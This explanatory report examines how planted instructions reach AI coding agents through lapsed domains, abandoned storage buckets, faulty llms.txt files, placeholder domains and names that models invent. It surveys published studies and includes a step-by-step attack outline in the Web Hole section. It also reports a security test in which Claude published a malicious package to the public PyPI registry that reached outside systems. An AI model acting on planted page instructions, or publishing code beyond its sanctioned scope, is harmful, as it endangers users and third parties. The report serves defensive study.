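# Malicious instructions delivered to AI agents through expired domains and links

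## How an AI agent reads the web, and how a page can give it orders

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as search, page retrieval or a terminal to carry out a task. When an agent opens a web page, the model reads the page's text and sometimes acts on instructions in it. If the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, someone else can register the name and publish anything at the addresses under it. An attacker can therefore take over an address that people, search engines or documents already point to, place instructions there, and wait for an agent to read them. The attacker needs no access to the agent or to its user's computer.

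Coding agents, which write and run software for a developer, are a useful running example because they read web pages and run commands in the same session. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight widely used coding agents and describes tools for handling files and running terminal commands as their common core. Seven of the eight could also reach the web through a search tool, a browser or a fetch tool, which downloads a page for the agent and often returns a summary instead of the page.

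### A coding agent looks something up

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to bring an old project up to date. The agent starts the build in the terminal, and the build fails with an error that names an obscure library. The model's context is all the text available to it when it produces its next output. It now contains the developer's request, the standing instructions from the agent's maker, the files opened so far and the error message. The model's next output can be a reply to the developer or a request to use a tool. If it is a tool request, the software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model produces another output. This loop repeats until the task is done.

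The obvious next step is a search, a process Anthropic documents in some detail for its coding agent, Claude Code. The company says the search tool sends the query to Anthropic's search service, may refine it over as many as eight searches in one call, and returns only the titles and addresses of the results. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (Shilkov, 2025), a developer's inspection of the running program, adds that the service also supplies the date of each page's last update, which Claude Code discarded. The model therefore picks a result by its title, address and place in the list. The list doesn't show who owns a site or how long they have owned it.

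Suppose the library's documentation site comes up near the top. The model calls the fetch tool with that address and a question, such as how to resolve the error. Anthropic and Shilkov between them describe what follows:

1. The tool upgrades the address to HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, and checks the domain with a service that Anthropic runs. Shilkov supposes that this service keeps a list of obviously malicious domains, but he could not see its rules.
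2. It downloads the page. If the server redirects to another page on the same host, the tool follows. If the redirect leads to a different host, the tool stops and reports the new address, and the model has to make a second call to go there.
3. It converts the page to plain formatted text and reads up to 100,000 characters of it.
4. For most fetches, a separate model call then answers the question from that text. The main model receives the answer and never has the page in its context.

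In October 2025, Shilkov found that a small, fast model, Haiku 3.5, did the last step, summarizing the page. Anthropic calls this process "lossy by design" because the question determines what the model returns. For tasks that need the unprocessed page, Anthropic's documentation suggests curl, a terminal command that downloads files without summarizing them.

Other fetch tools pass the full text of the page to the main model. Anthropic's documentation *Web fetch tool* describes one such tool, for developers who build their own agents. A newer version lets the model write code to filter the text first. An average page of 10 kilobytes takes up about 2,500 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. The tool can fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. This is meant to reduce the risk of exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone who should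 not have it, because a model that could compose any address could write the data into one. The rule does little against a planted link, because once the agent has fetched a page, the links in its text have appeared in the conversation too.

Finally, the agent acts on the answer it found. If the library has a new name and one line of configuration needs changing, the agent edits the file, runs the command to install the renamed library, and tries the build again. The developer may not have approved that command. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before running it, but Anthropic now starts interactive terminal sessions in "auto mode", where a second model, called a classifier, reviews proposed actions and makes most of these decisions for the developer.

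### Instructions and data in one context

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) was the first full account of how retrieved text can give a language model orders. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an application that retrieves text also exposes the model to words written by third parties, who may never have met the user. They named the attack indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in material the agent reads. They demonstrated it on code-completion tools, test applications of their own, and Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. In one case, the chat assistant in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser took instructions from text on the open page that was invisible to the user.

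The weakness was not particular to those early products. Three years later, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives essentially the same explanation: applications put the developer's instructions and other people's data into a single natural-language context, and no reliable mechanism keeps the two apart.

Ordinary software usually has a mechanism for separating commands from other text. A mail program can display a message that reads "delete all files" without deleting anything, because its code never treats the body of a message as a command. A language model receives everything as one long sequence of text. The surrounding software can add labels to mark where the user's request ends and the fetched page begins, but the labels are part of the same sequence. Training can make a model more likely to respect the labels but doesn't guarantee that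 it will, and an attacker can keep looking for wording that makes the model ignore them. Greshake and colleagues compare processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code, and the comparison is close to literal for an agent with a terminal.

A stricter model would not entirely solve the problem, because the agent in the example went to the web for installation instructions. If it refused to follow anything it read on a page, it could not fix the build. It has to decide which instructions serve the developer's request, and a planted one can look as if it does. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, designed their attacks on browser agents to exploit this difficulty. They disguised the planted text as a system notice or a helpful refinement of the task, rather than commanding the model to abandon the task. An instruction to install a differently named package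 would fit into a page of documentation at least as easily.

The summary step offers some protection against prompt injection, but it can still pass an attacker's command to the main model. Anthropic lists the step among Claude Code's safeguards, and an earlier version of Anthropic's security page explained that a separate context window keeps potentially malicious prompts away from the main model. Shilkov, who labels his thoughts on the design as speculation, calls it "a solid first gate" because an attacker would have to trick the small model and then trick the main one through the small model's paraphrase. But the prompt template he recorded puts the page and the question into one block of text, and its rules cover brevity, quotation and copyright. None of them forbids the small model from following instructions in the page. Some attacks also don't need to trick the small model. If the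 question is which command fixes an error, and the page presents the attacker's command as the fix, an accurate summary will contain that command.

More than one company's product is exposed. Lee and colleagues tested eight coding agents, of which four had a search tool and four had a fetch tool. In every agent that had them, these tools could carry an outsider's instruction into the model. The user did not have to approve anything, although an attentive user could have noticed the text on the screen. Anthropic cautions that no system is "completely immune to all attacks".

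### How a domain name changes hands

The documentation site's address in the example contains a domain name. The person or organisation that holds the name, called the registrant, registers it through a company called a registrar for a fixed term, typically one to ten years, and keeps it by renewing. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the naming system, sets the rules for generic endings such as .com and .org. A separate operator, called the registry, keeps the master list of names for each ending.

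The Domain Name System, or DNS, is the directory that turns a domain name into the numeric address of a machine. When the fetch tool requests a page, the computer it runs on looks up the name and connects to the machine at that address. The registrant controls the name's entries in the directory, so a new registrant can send all of a site's visitors to a different machine without changing any of the links to the site.

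Losing a domain by accident takes some time. ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy*, which has bound registrars since 2013, requires them to send reminders about a month and about a week before expiry, and another within five days after it. But if the registrant's only contact address is on the expiring domain, the later reminders may go to a mailbox that has stopped working. ICANN therefore recommends giving a second address on a different domain.

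What happens after expiry depends partly on the registrar, which may delete the registration at once or allow a grace period for late renewal. ICANN's *Part V*, a blog post for registrants, puts that period at 1 to 45 days, while a leaflet from ICANN (2017) gives 0 to 45; the difference hardly matters, since the period is optional. ICANN's *FAQs for Registrants* (2018) supply the last stages. Together the documents give this sequence for a name that the registrar deletes:

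| Stage | Length | What visitors find | Who can have the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace period after expiry | 0 to 45 days, at the registrar's choice | The old site or a notice of expiry; the registrar must cut the old DNS for at least the last eight days, or throughout if the period is shorter | The old registrant, by renewing |
| Redemption period after deletion | 30 days | Nothing | The old registrant, possibly for an extra fee |
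| Pending deletion | 5 days | Nothing | Nobody |
| Release | No limit | Whatever a new registrant publishes | Anyone, first come, first served |

On these figures, a deleted name becomes available between 35 and 80 days after it expires, and the site is offline for at least the final 35 days. That would give the owner, or a program that checks links, some chance to notice. But ICANN notes that if the old registrant does not renew during the grace period, the registrar may instead auction the name or move it into its own portfolio. The 30-day redemption period follows a deletion, so a name sold this way can pass to a stranger without it. Country-code endings such as .uk and .io fall outside these rules. DNSimple's *Domain Expiration Reference*, a registrar's help page, warns that some have different periods and that others delete a name immediately on expiry.

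The new registrant controls every address under the domain name but does not receive the old site's files. They also gain the domain's residual trust, which is the trust it still has from links, search rankings or lists after its previous owner has gone.

HTTPS does not reveal that a domain has changed hands. An HTTPS connection normally requires the server to present a valid certificate, and issuers will give one to anyone who can show that they control the domain name, for instance by placing a specified file on the website or adding a record to its DNS. A new registrant can do either within minutes. The certificate proves that the holder controls the name, but not how long they have had it or who had it before. Some certificates also include the verified name of an organisation, but ordinary software accepts any valid certificate without comparing it with the last one, so the coding agent's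 fetch tool treats the documentation site as equally secure under its new owner.

### Channel, instruction and effect

Suppose the library's maintainers let their domain lapse two years ago, a stranger registered it, and the page the agent fetches now recommends the stranger's package. We can describe the attack in three parts. The delivery channel is the route by which planted text reaches the agent, which here consists of the search result, the lapsed domain behind it and the fetch tool. The planted instruction is the line that recommends the package. The effect is what the agent does as a result, and what happens on the developer's machine once the package runs.

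Greshake and colleagues similarly catalogued the ways of delivering an injection separately from the threats it poses. Shapira and colleagues divide an attack into finer steps: the attacker plants the text, the agent collects it with the rest of the page, the model interprets it as part of the task, and the agent carries it out. An attack can fail at any of these steps. The agent may choose another search result, the summary may omit the planted text, the model may disregard it, or a permission check may stop the command.

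The parts also vary independently. An attacker could post the same recommendation in a forum comment without taking over a domain, and the owner of a lapsed domain could use it only for advertising. The effect depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that can only search and write may mislead its user, whereas one with a terminal may run the attacker's program. Lee and colleagues got five of their eight coding agents to run arbitrary commands, and four to send out data from anywhere on the machine, without any approval from the user.

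The planted instruction is the hardest part to define precisely. A hidden line telling AI systems to ignore their users is plainly an injection. A page that merely gives the wrong package name isn't aimed specifically at AI systems, and a human developer might follow it too. But it can have the same effect on a coding agent, and a defence that checks only for text addressed to AI systems would miss it.

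Greshake and colleagues described attacks in stages, in which a short planted instruction makes the model fetch a longer one from another address. The first page the agent opens then needs to contain only the short instruction, and the longer, harmful one can be on a site that appeared in no search result.

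## Expired domains and the trust their new owners inherit

The stranger who registered the library's lapsed domain inherited its incoming links and search engine listing, and did not have to build them up. *Domain-Z* (Lever, Walls and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term residual trust for this inheritance, and uses it to cover a domain's whole historical reputation, bad as well as good.

In 2013 the makers of a religious film bought a domain to promote it. Facebook's spam filter blocked their links because a previous owner had used the domain for spam, and nobody had updated the filter's records to show the change of owner. An attacker can exploit the same kind of outdated record by buying a domain with a good reputation.

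### Who still relies on a lapsed domain

Search engines lead an agent to pages its user never mentioned. A search engine answers queries from an index, a stored record of the pages its crawler has visited. This record is always somewhat out of date, so a page can keep its place in the results after its site has gone offline or passed to someone else.

Links in documents last even longer, because they keep pointing to an address until somebody edits them. Lever and colleagues describe an unofficial collection of multimedia packages for Debian, a version of Linux. Blogs and how-to articles linked to the collection, and many users added its address to the list of places their computers fetch software from. The collection's owner later moved it to a new domain and let the old one expire, and someone unknown to the Debian community registered the old domain. The new owner could then offer updates,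 including updates to the core of the system, to every machine that still listed the address. Digital signatures gave users a way to reject these updates, but many might have ignored the warnings. Debian's maintainers had to ask people to remove the address by hand.

Some software contacts a domain without anyone following a link. Lever and colleagues inspected about 40,000 browser plugins from Mozilla's store. They found 159 expired domains that anyone could register among the sites the plugins contacted and the plugin authors' contact details. Some of the plugins had tens of thousands of installations.

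Whoever buys an expired domain can also receive mail sent to any address under it, including password-reset messages. Hundreds of contact entries at the registries that allocate IP addresses used email addresses on expired domains, so someone who bought one of those domains could have reset the password for the associated registry account and taken it over.

Lists of approved domains have the same weakness. According to Lever and colleagues, harmless domains often stay on such lists after changing owners because the people who maintain the lists can't easily find out about the change. Help Net Security's *Zombie linkages are keeping expired domains trusted for years* describes research at USC and the University of Twente on HTTPS certificates, the Java software repository Maven Central and a naming system for cryptocurrency. In all three, records of trust in a domain's former owner could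 remain active after someone else had taken control.

The weeks an expired domain spends offline before its release do not always give enough warning. Benedictine University relied partly on an outside company's servers for its DNS. When that company's domain expired in 2012, the university's other DNS servers kept answering, which hid the outage. A search-optimisation company then bought the domain and directed some of the university's traffic to an advertising site. The misdirection was intermittent because it depended on which server answered. An old search result can also hide a lapse, because it looks the same whether or not the site behind it still exists.

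### Four ways to take over an address

People tend to discuss expired domains together with several other openings for attackers. All of these openings differ in what the attacker takes over, and therefore in who could notice and fix the problem.

| Case | What the attacker takes over | What the attacker then controls | What the earlier owner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domain | The registration of the name | Every address under the domain, and its email | Very little, once someone else has registered it |
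| Dangling DNS record | A cloud resource that a live record still points to | One hostname under a domain that the owner still holds | Delete the record |
| Abandoned storage bucket | The bucket's name at the cloud provider | Every file address in the bucket | Remove any links to it that they control |
| Hacked live site | The server, or an account that manages it | Whatever the break-in reached | Discover the intrusion and repair the site |

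A dangling DNS record is a live record that points a name to a cloud resource its owner has given up. Suppose a company stores its blog's files in a bucket, a named storage space at a cloud provider, and adds a DNS record that sends visitors there. If the company later deletes the bucket but forgets the record, anyone who creates a bucket with the same name can publish at the blog's address. watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later* (2025) calls this attack simple and extremely common. Checking the domain's age or registrant would not reveal the attack, because the company still owns the domain.

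Links to an abandoned Amazon bucket point directly to the bucket at an address on Amazon's own domain. Amazon owns that domain throughout, and an attacker needs only an Amazon account and the bucket's old name to take over the links.

Hacking a live site takes more work than taking over an abandoned address, although AI agents have made it cheaper. The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, a Reuters report from October 2026, describes a hacker who left the job almost entirely to agents. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watched the campaign and estimated that each successful break-in cost about US$50. Each one took around 23 hours of probing. watchTowr spent a little over US$400 on some 150 abandoned buckets, or about US$3 each, including the cost of logging the visits. The price difference no longer looks decisive,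 but the owner of a hacked site may still notice the break-in, whereas usually nobody is watching an abandoned address.

### What researchers found when they looked

Lever and colleagues were the first to measure criminal use of expired domains on a large scale. They compared three sets of domains collected between late 2008 and mid-2015: about 179 million that had expired, 320,009 that had appeared on eight public blacklists, and 6.1 million that had received requests from malware that researchers ran under observation. They used the order of events to infer whether the abuse came before or after a domain expired.

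Lever and colleagues found 27,758 domains that were blacklisted only after they expired, 8.7% of the blacklisted names. Malware contacted 238,279 domains only after they had expired, 3.9% of the names in the malware set. The blacklist count is stronger evidence because people had reviewed those lists, while the researchers describe a request from malware as an indicator of abuse but not a guarantee of it. The blacklist cases rose from 784 in 2009–2012 to over 9,000 in 2014 alone.

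Of the 179 million expired names, 27,758 is about 1.5 in 10,000. The true share is probably higher, because blacklists miss a lot. Only 1.4% of the domains that malware contacted after they expired ever appeared on a blacklist. Still, most expired names in the data show no sign of abuse. An attacker has to find the few that still have useful visitors, and criminals evidently think the search is worthwhile. In 2026 the network security company Infoblox still described buying expired domains for their reputation as a well-known trick.

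*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) extended the problem from people and ordinary software to machine learning. Many datasets for training image models are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images afresh. The people who compile the list see the images as they are at the time. If a domain on the list later expires, its next owner can substitute other images, which everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards will receive.

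The share of images on expired domains ranged from 0.09% in a dataset released in 2023 to 6.48% in one from 2010. Carlini and colleagues then priced the domains, starting with those that hosted the most images per dollar. For less than US$60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset, which earlier research had found was enough for some kinds of poisoning. In LAION-400M, 0.01% is roughly 40,000 of about 408 million images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and some of its domains had already expired by the day of its release. For US$1,000, an attacker could have bought enough of them that day to control 0.1% of its images.

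To find out whether anyone still downloaded from these addresses, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets. They obtained HTTPS certificates for the domains, answered every request for an image with an error, and logged what arrived. About 15 million requests came in each month, many of them from crawlers and other visitors with no interest in the datasets. The researchers therefore counted a download only when a single internet address requested at least 90% of a dataset's images on their domains, and when at least half of its requests there were for those images. For one dataset, this reduced 2,401 visiting addresses a month to 64. Over 800 downloads remained in total, and the buyers could have poisoned any of them. (The paper counts these over six months, though it also says that the server ran for twelve.)

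Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used the method. They searched one dataset for domains whose owner and images had both changed, and found one match among domains hosting more than ten images. Its new owner, a domain speculator, returned an advertisement for every image. They found nothing malicious in a similar search of LAION-400M.

The storage-bucket study began in November 2024. watchTowr, which sells a platform for finding weaknesses in its clients' internet-facing systems, adapted its tools to search the web for references to deleted Amazon buckets. It concentrated on buckets that governments, large companies and major open-source projects seemed to have used. It registered any interesting names that were available and recorded who requested what from the buckets. Registering a bucket only required typing its old name into a form.

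The buckets received more than 8 million requests in two months. The requests were for software updates, ready-to-run programs for Windows, Linux and macOS, virtual machine images, and configuration files for remote-access systems. watchTowr traced requests to government and military networks, banks, universities and security companies. One bucket had apparently held updates for an antivirus company's Linux product, and computers were still automatically checking it for new versions.

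Trusted pages also linked to the buckets. A 2012 security advisory on the website of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommended a patch and linked to a bucket that had since become available for anyone to claim. An attacker could have put any program at that address. CISA removed the link after watchTowr reported it, and Amazon took over all the buckets so that nobody could claim them again.

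The figure of 8 million counts requests, and a single machine that checks for updates every hour makes about 1,400 of them in two months. watchTowr also did not filter its total the way Carlini and colleagues filtered theirs. A request doesn't show that a machine would have run whatever it received, since some update programs reject files without a valid signature. But the logs show that automated systems keep returning to abandoned addresses for months or years, and that whoever claims an address can choose the reply.

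### The Web Hole study

In October 2026, AIR Research Lab published a study of whether AI agents could reach abandoned addresses through an ordinary web search, an attack it named "Web Hole". *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the lab as the research arm of AIR Security, a security company. The lab therefore has a commercial interest in the danger it describes. Two press accounts, *Web Hole attack targets AI agents via abandoned sites* (Lagonsin, 2026) and *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит* ("The domain died, but the search engine remembers it") (Antipov, 2026), report the same figures.

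AIR compiled about 2,000 queries that an agent might make during an ordinary session and examined the roughly 6,500 sites that the searches returned. Thirty-six were on domains that no longer had an owner and that anyone could buy. One of these came up in a search about a Python error, and another in a search about a feature of AngularJS, a framework for building web applications.

A deleted .com domain stays offline for at least 35 days before anyone can register it again, so a search engine that returns a .com available to register has probably been listing a dead site for at least that long.

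AIR also found live sites with text addressed to AI agents, sites that showed agents a different page from the one people saw in their browsers, and a GitHub repository with malicious commands in its README file. These sites are separate from the 36 free domains, and neither press account gives their number.

#### What the 36 domains are a share of

Thirty-six out of 6,500 sites is about 0.55%, or one in 180. The share of an agent's searches that lead to a free domain may be different, because a search returns several sites and the same site can appear in many searches. If each of the 36 appeared for exactly one query, and no query returned two of them, then 36 of the 2,000 queries would be affected, or 1.8%. If each appeared for five queries, still without overlap, the share would be 9%. It would fall below 1.8% if several free domains appeared together in the results of the same few queries.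 The published figures aren't detailed enough to determine which of these is closest.

Even the correct share of queries would not measure the share of agents at risk, because agents open only some of the results they receive and visit the top result more often than lower ones. The researchers also chose queries that seemed plausible rather than sampling what agents really search for, so a question that thousands of agents ask every day counts the same as one that nobody has ever asked.

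Another measure, exposure rate, is the share of searches or fetches that return malicious material to an agent. It was zero for the 36 domains when AIR checked them, because they were unregistered and so had no websites. AIR has since published a separate benchmark that counts malicious search results.

The 0.55% is in the same range as the shares in the image datasets, such as the 0.71% of LAION-400M's images that were on expired domains, although the first figure counts sites and the second counts images. Still, one might have hoped for a clearly lower figure from search, because a search engine revisits the web continually, while a dataset's list never changes after publication.

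#### The attack, step by step

An attacker would proceed roughly as follows.

1. The attacker lists questions that agents are likely to search for, runs the searches and notes which domains come back.
2. They check which of those domains are free. A failed DNS lookup is only a hint, since a registered name can also lack DNS records, but a registrar can confirm whether the name is for sale.
3. They register a domain, point it at their own server and obtain an HTTPS certificate.
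4. They publish a page at the exact address in the search results, written or copied to fit the old listing, with the planted instruction worked into it.
5. Someone's agent makes a similar search, receives the old listing and opens the page.
6. The fetch tool passes on the text or a summary of it. If the instruction survives, it enters the agent's context as part of the answer to a question that the agent itself asked.

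The user may see very little of this. Lagonsin points out that when a tool returns a model-written summary, people have few ways to check what the model took from the page.

In the fourth step, the attacker can't be sure that the new page will keep the old page's search ranking. The search engine's crawler will eventually visit the new page, and the engine may then keep the ranking, lower it or drop the page altogether. A close imitation of the old page presumably has the best chance of keeping its place. The press accounts don't include measurements of how long an inherited ranking lasts after a domain changes hands, so it is hard to say whether the attacker would have days or months.

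#### Taking over a ranking or building one

AIR describes a second way to get malicious content into search results. The attacker starts a new site, fills it with useful material until a search engine ranks it well, and then changes the content. AIR presents taking over a dead site as easier, which seems right for a single attack. A lapsed domain already appears in the results and costs a registration fee, while a new site needs months of work and may never rank.

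However, the comparison leaves out some advantages of building a site. An attacker who builds one can choose its subject, while a buyer of lapsed domains has to take whatever has expired. Buyers also compete for good names. Lever and colleagues describe groups that pool their resources to register valuable domains within seconds of release, so the names that stay free are mostly ones that professional buyers missed or did not want. Those buyers look for traffic and brand value, and may well overlook a page that answers one obscure programming question, even though an agent stuck on that question would open it.

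The two methods would also leave different traces. A takeover usually involves a break in the domain's registration and a period offline, both of which a defender could look for. A site that one person builds up and later changes has an unbroken history under a single owner.

### From available to exploited

AIR showed that the addresses were available and that a search engine still returned them, but not that attackers had used them. Antipov writes that AIR describes a possible route and offers no evidence of mass compromises through free domains. The study could hardly have found such attacks among the 36 names, because a domain that an attacker has bought is no longer free. It would have appeared as an ordinary working website among the other 6,464 or so sites. The count of 36 therefore excludes every lapsed domain that someone has registered again, whether for good purposes or bad.

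Evidence for the remaining parts of the attack comes from other sources. Lever and colleagues found that criminals buy lapsed domains for their reputation, and watchTowr logged automated systems returning to abandoned addresses. Agents sometimes follow instructions in the pages they read, and people plant such instructions on public websites. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) summarises two investigations, one by Google and one by the security vendor Forcepoint. Google scanned successive copies of a public web archive and found that prompt injections it classed as malicious increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

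Neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint saw the same templates for planted instructions on several domains, which suggested to its researchers that someone was using organised tools. But it is unclear from the summary whether any of the sites were on lapsed domains, and an attacker can plant text on their own site, or in a comment on someone else's, without taking over a domain. The attack AIR warns about, in which someone buys a lapsed domain to reach agents and succeeds, remains a reasonable inference from separate findings.

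Researchers could test this with the method Carlini and colleagues used on image datasets, by registering some of the 36 domains, answering every request with a harmless error page and counting the visits. Telling agents apart from crawlers and people would be the hard part. A dataset download is recognisable because one machine requests hundreds of listed images, often in the order of the list, but an agent looking up a Python error may request a single page once.

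## Addresses that nobody owned: errors in documentation, placeholders and inventions

Besides expired domains, agents may look up web addresses and package names that nobody has ever registered. A company's installation guide may misspell a package name, an example may use a made-up web address, or a language model may invent a plausible name. The agent relies on that source and often doesn't check who, if anyone, owns the name, so whoever registers it first controls what the agent receives.

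Many of these names refer to software packages rather than websites. Developers install packages from public registries, chiefly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Anyone can publish there for free under an unclaimed name, and a single command can download a package and run code from it.

### Errors in documentation written for agents

Some websites publish a plain-text file named llms.txt that describes the site for AI agents, and sometimes a longer version named llms-full.txt. On a software company's site, the file often includes installation commands, so an agent can find them without reading the full documentation.

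In August 2026, researchers at an Israeli start-up searched these files for names that nobody had registered. The start-up was still operating without publicity, but Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* identifies it as Pandex. According to Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026), the start-up scanned 6,214 live domains of defence contractors, big technology firms and Fortune 500 companies. It found 8,265 files, and on 120 sites a file cited at least one unregistered package or domain.

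That is 1.9% of the domains. If some domains had no such file, the share among sites that did would be higher, up to about 2.9% if all of those sites had both versions. Хакер's *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026) ("Errors in llms.txt force Claude, Codex and Hermes to run other people's code") counts 227 faulty instructions in all. Tom's Hardware gives slightly different totals of 237 references in 8,565 files.

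TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* attributes these mistakes to human error, renamed or abandoned packages, faulty copying, and incorrect documentation written by a language model. Tom's Hardware also mentions expired registrations and abandoned addresses at hosting companies, so some of the cited domains had once had owners. People rarely open an llms.txt file in a browser, so a mistake in one can go unnoticed for a long time.

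Pandex then registered a handful of the free names and published harmless packages that contacted its server when they ran. The first contact came after four minutes, and within an hour one came from a Fortune 500 company's network. A few dozen more followed, from other large companies and from start-ups. The packages also recorded which programs had started each installation, including the coding agents Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

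Nobody has yet run a test like this on AIR's 36 free domains. The record of parent programs helps distinguish agents from other visitors, which matters because some machines install new packages only to inspect them. Sophos, a security company, reports that during a security test, Claude found a document with instructions for developers to install a Python package that was missing from PyPI. Claude then published a malicious package under that name on the real registry. The package was online for about an hour and reached 15 outside systems, including a security company's scanner that routinely installs and analyses PyPI packages. Some of Pandex's few dozen contacts may also have come from scanners, and the published accounts don't include the number that involved an agent.

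Pandex also tested agents directly by asking them, in one plain sentence, to use all of a vendor's documentation to build and run a project with the vendor's software. The request did not mention llms.txt or contain a link. According to Tom's Hardware, two OpenAI models, Luna and Sol, ran the test package at least 90% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 on its medium effort setting ran it 30% of the time. These rates apply to agents that had a reason to consult the faulty documentation.

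A faulty name in a typical llms.txt file probably reaches nobody, because most of these files have few readers or none. Search Engine Journal's *97% Of LLMS.txt Files Got No Requests, Ahrefs Data Shows* reports an analysis by Ahrefs, which sells search optimisation tools. Of roughly 38,000 sites with a valid file, only about 1,100 received any request for it in May 2026. Coding agents made 10% of the requests, and many of the others came from audit tools and ordinary web crawlers. Ahrefs's sample differs from Pandex's, however, and large software vendors may well get more visits from coding agents than the average site.

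### The command in Clerk's file

In one case, somebody had claimed a name before Pandex found it. Clerk, which sells user login software, had published an llms.txt file containing a command that began with npx, a tool for running JavaScript programs. npx runs the named program if it is already on the machine. Otherwise, it offers to download a package of the same name from npm.

According to Хакер, Clerk explained that an agent was safe if it had installed the program from one of Clerk's own packages, a code-checking plugin. The command was evidently correct for anyone who had the plugin, but without it npx would look in the public registry, where an unknown party had registered the name and Clerk never had. Clerk corrected the problem after Pandex warned it.

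Press accounts describe the stranger's package as malware, though its known behaviour was fairly mild. OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious software, dates from 24 July 2026 and describes a package with no working code apart from commands that ran on installation. According to a fuller copy of the entry from the security company Mondoo, those commands sent the user's name, the machine's name, the current folder and the time to an outside server. The entry calls the package a reconnaissance probe. Its publisher may have been a criminal looking for victims or another researcher running much the same experiment as Pandex. Either could have released a more harmful version at any time.

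### Placeholders in examples

Technical examples often need a placeholder for the reader's own web address. Internet standards bodies have reserved a few names for this that nobody can register, including example.com. But many writers make up a more natural-looking address, such as a phrase meaning "your company" with an ordinary ending like .com, and a stranger can register it.

Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that Manifold Security found placeholder domains of this kind in about 359,000 files on GitHub, a site for sharing source code, and in 349 agent skills. An agent skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that extends what an agent can do. The domains redirected visitors to scam sites and used cloaking, meaning they showed different pages to different visitors. Manifold saw the redirects on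 macOS computers.

Manifold sells a platform that finds and scores the add-ons connected to a customer's agents. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it had indexed more than 206,000 skills, plugins and similar items by May 2026. If the 349 skills came from that index, they made up about 0.17% of it and a larger share of the skills alone.

The two counts measure citations, not how often agents visit the domains. A person knows to replace a placeholder before running an example, and an agent usually will too. An agent that leaves the placeholder in sends its request to the stranger's server, along with any password or access key it has filled in. The scam redirects seem to be aimed at people, and Claude Code's fetch tool would not automatically follow one to another host. But the owner of a placeholder domain could replace the redirect with instructions for agents without any change to the skills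 that cite the domain.

### Names that models invent

Language models also invent names that do not appear in any document. Security researchers use the term "slopsquatting" for an attack in which someone registers a package name that models tend to invent. The attack depends on repetition, because a name that a model invents only once is useless to an attacker.

Mittelstand Cafe's *Paket-Halluzination*, a German article that also promotes a company's product for checking AI-written code, summarises a peer-reviewed 2025 study by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues. The study examined 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In a smaller test, the researchers put the same questions to four of the models ten times, and 43% of the invented names appeared all ten times.

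The second is a preprint by Aleksandr Churilov, an independent researcher, who put the same kind of questions to five newer models in April 2026. The models invented between 4.62% and 6.10% of the package names they gave. All five invented the same 127 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of products from four different companies. But Churilov checked the names against package lists from January 2024, so he counted any real package published since then as invented. His count of 53 shared names that attackers could still register is more reliable because it is based on which names were available in April 2026.

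#### Phantom squatting

Unit 42 (2026) applied the same idea to web domains and called the attack phantom squatting. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells web address filters and other products that it recommends against this attack. Its researchers built a program that analyzed 913 brands and generated 685,339 questions about their websites, such as where to find a payment test system or an administrator's login page. They put the questions to two small, inexpensive models from 2025, at three randomness settings.

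The models produced 2.1 million different addresses, of which 37% did not work. The rate was 44.6% for one model and 27.5% for the other. It was still about 35% at the least random setting, so reducing randomness would not remove the problem.

Unit 42 used the dead addresses to compile a list of about 250,000 domains that anyone could register. This total is hard to reconcile with Unit 42's breakdown of those addresses. About half had an invented page on a real domain, and another 39.5% had an invented subdomain of a real domain. Only 10.8%, or roughly 87,600 addresses, were on a domain that did not exist. Each address contains one registrable domain, so these could supply at most about 87,600 domains, which would still give attackers plenty of choice.

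These rates also don't describe ordinary use. The program was designed to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to assume that whatever it is asked about exists. A model asked for the address of a portal that a company never built may well supply one. An agent with a search tool can look for the real site instead.

Unit 42 then watched for new registrations of the names on its list. It reports that several turned malicious 18 to 51 days after the models first produced them. On 8 March 2026, both models invented a domain resembling a postal service's online marketplace. Someone registered it on 31 March and used it to collect visitors' payment details. Another domain imitated a postal delivery service and offered a malicious Android app.

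These cases show that criminals sometimes use domain names that models also invent, but they don't prove that criminals are already exploiting the models' inventions, as Unit 42 claims. Criminals have long made up plausible variants of company names, such as by adding "login" or "business", and a model trained on human writing will tend to make up the same ones. One domain on the list had served a phishing campaign for 11 months before Unit 42's program generated it. The person behind the fake marketplace used an AI coding assistant to build the site, but there is no evidence that a model suggested its name. Unit 42 watched so many names that some matches would happen by chance, and it doesn't say how many of them were registered for harmless reasons. The known targets were people, and none of the cases includes an agent that visited one of these domains and was misled.

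#### HalluSquatting

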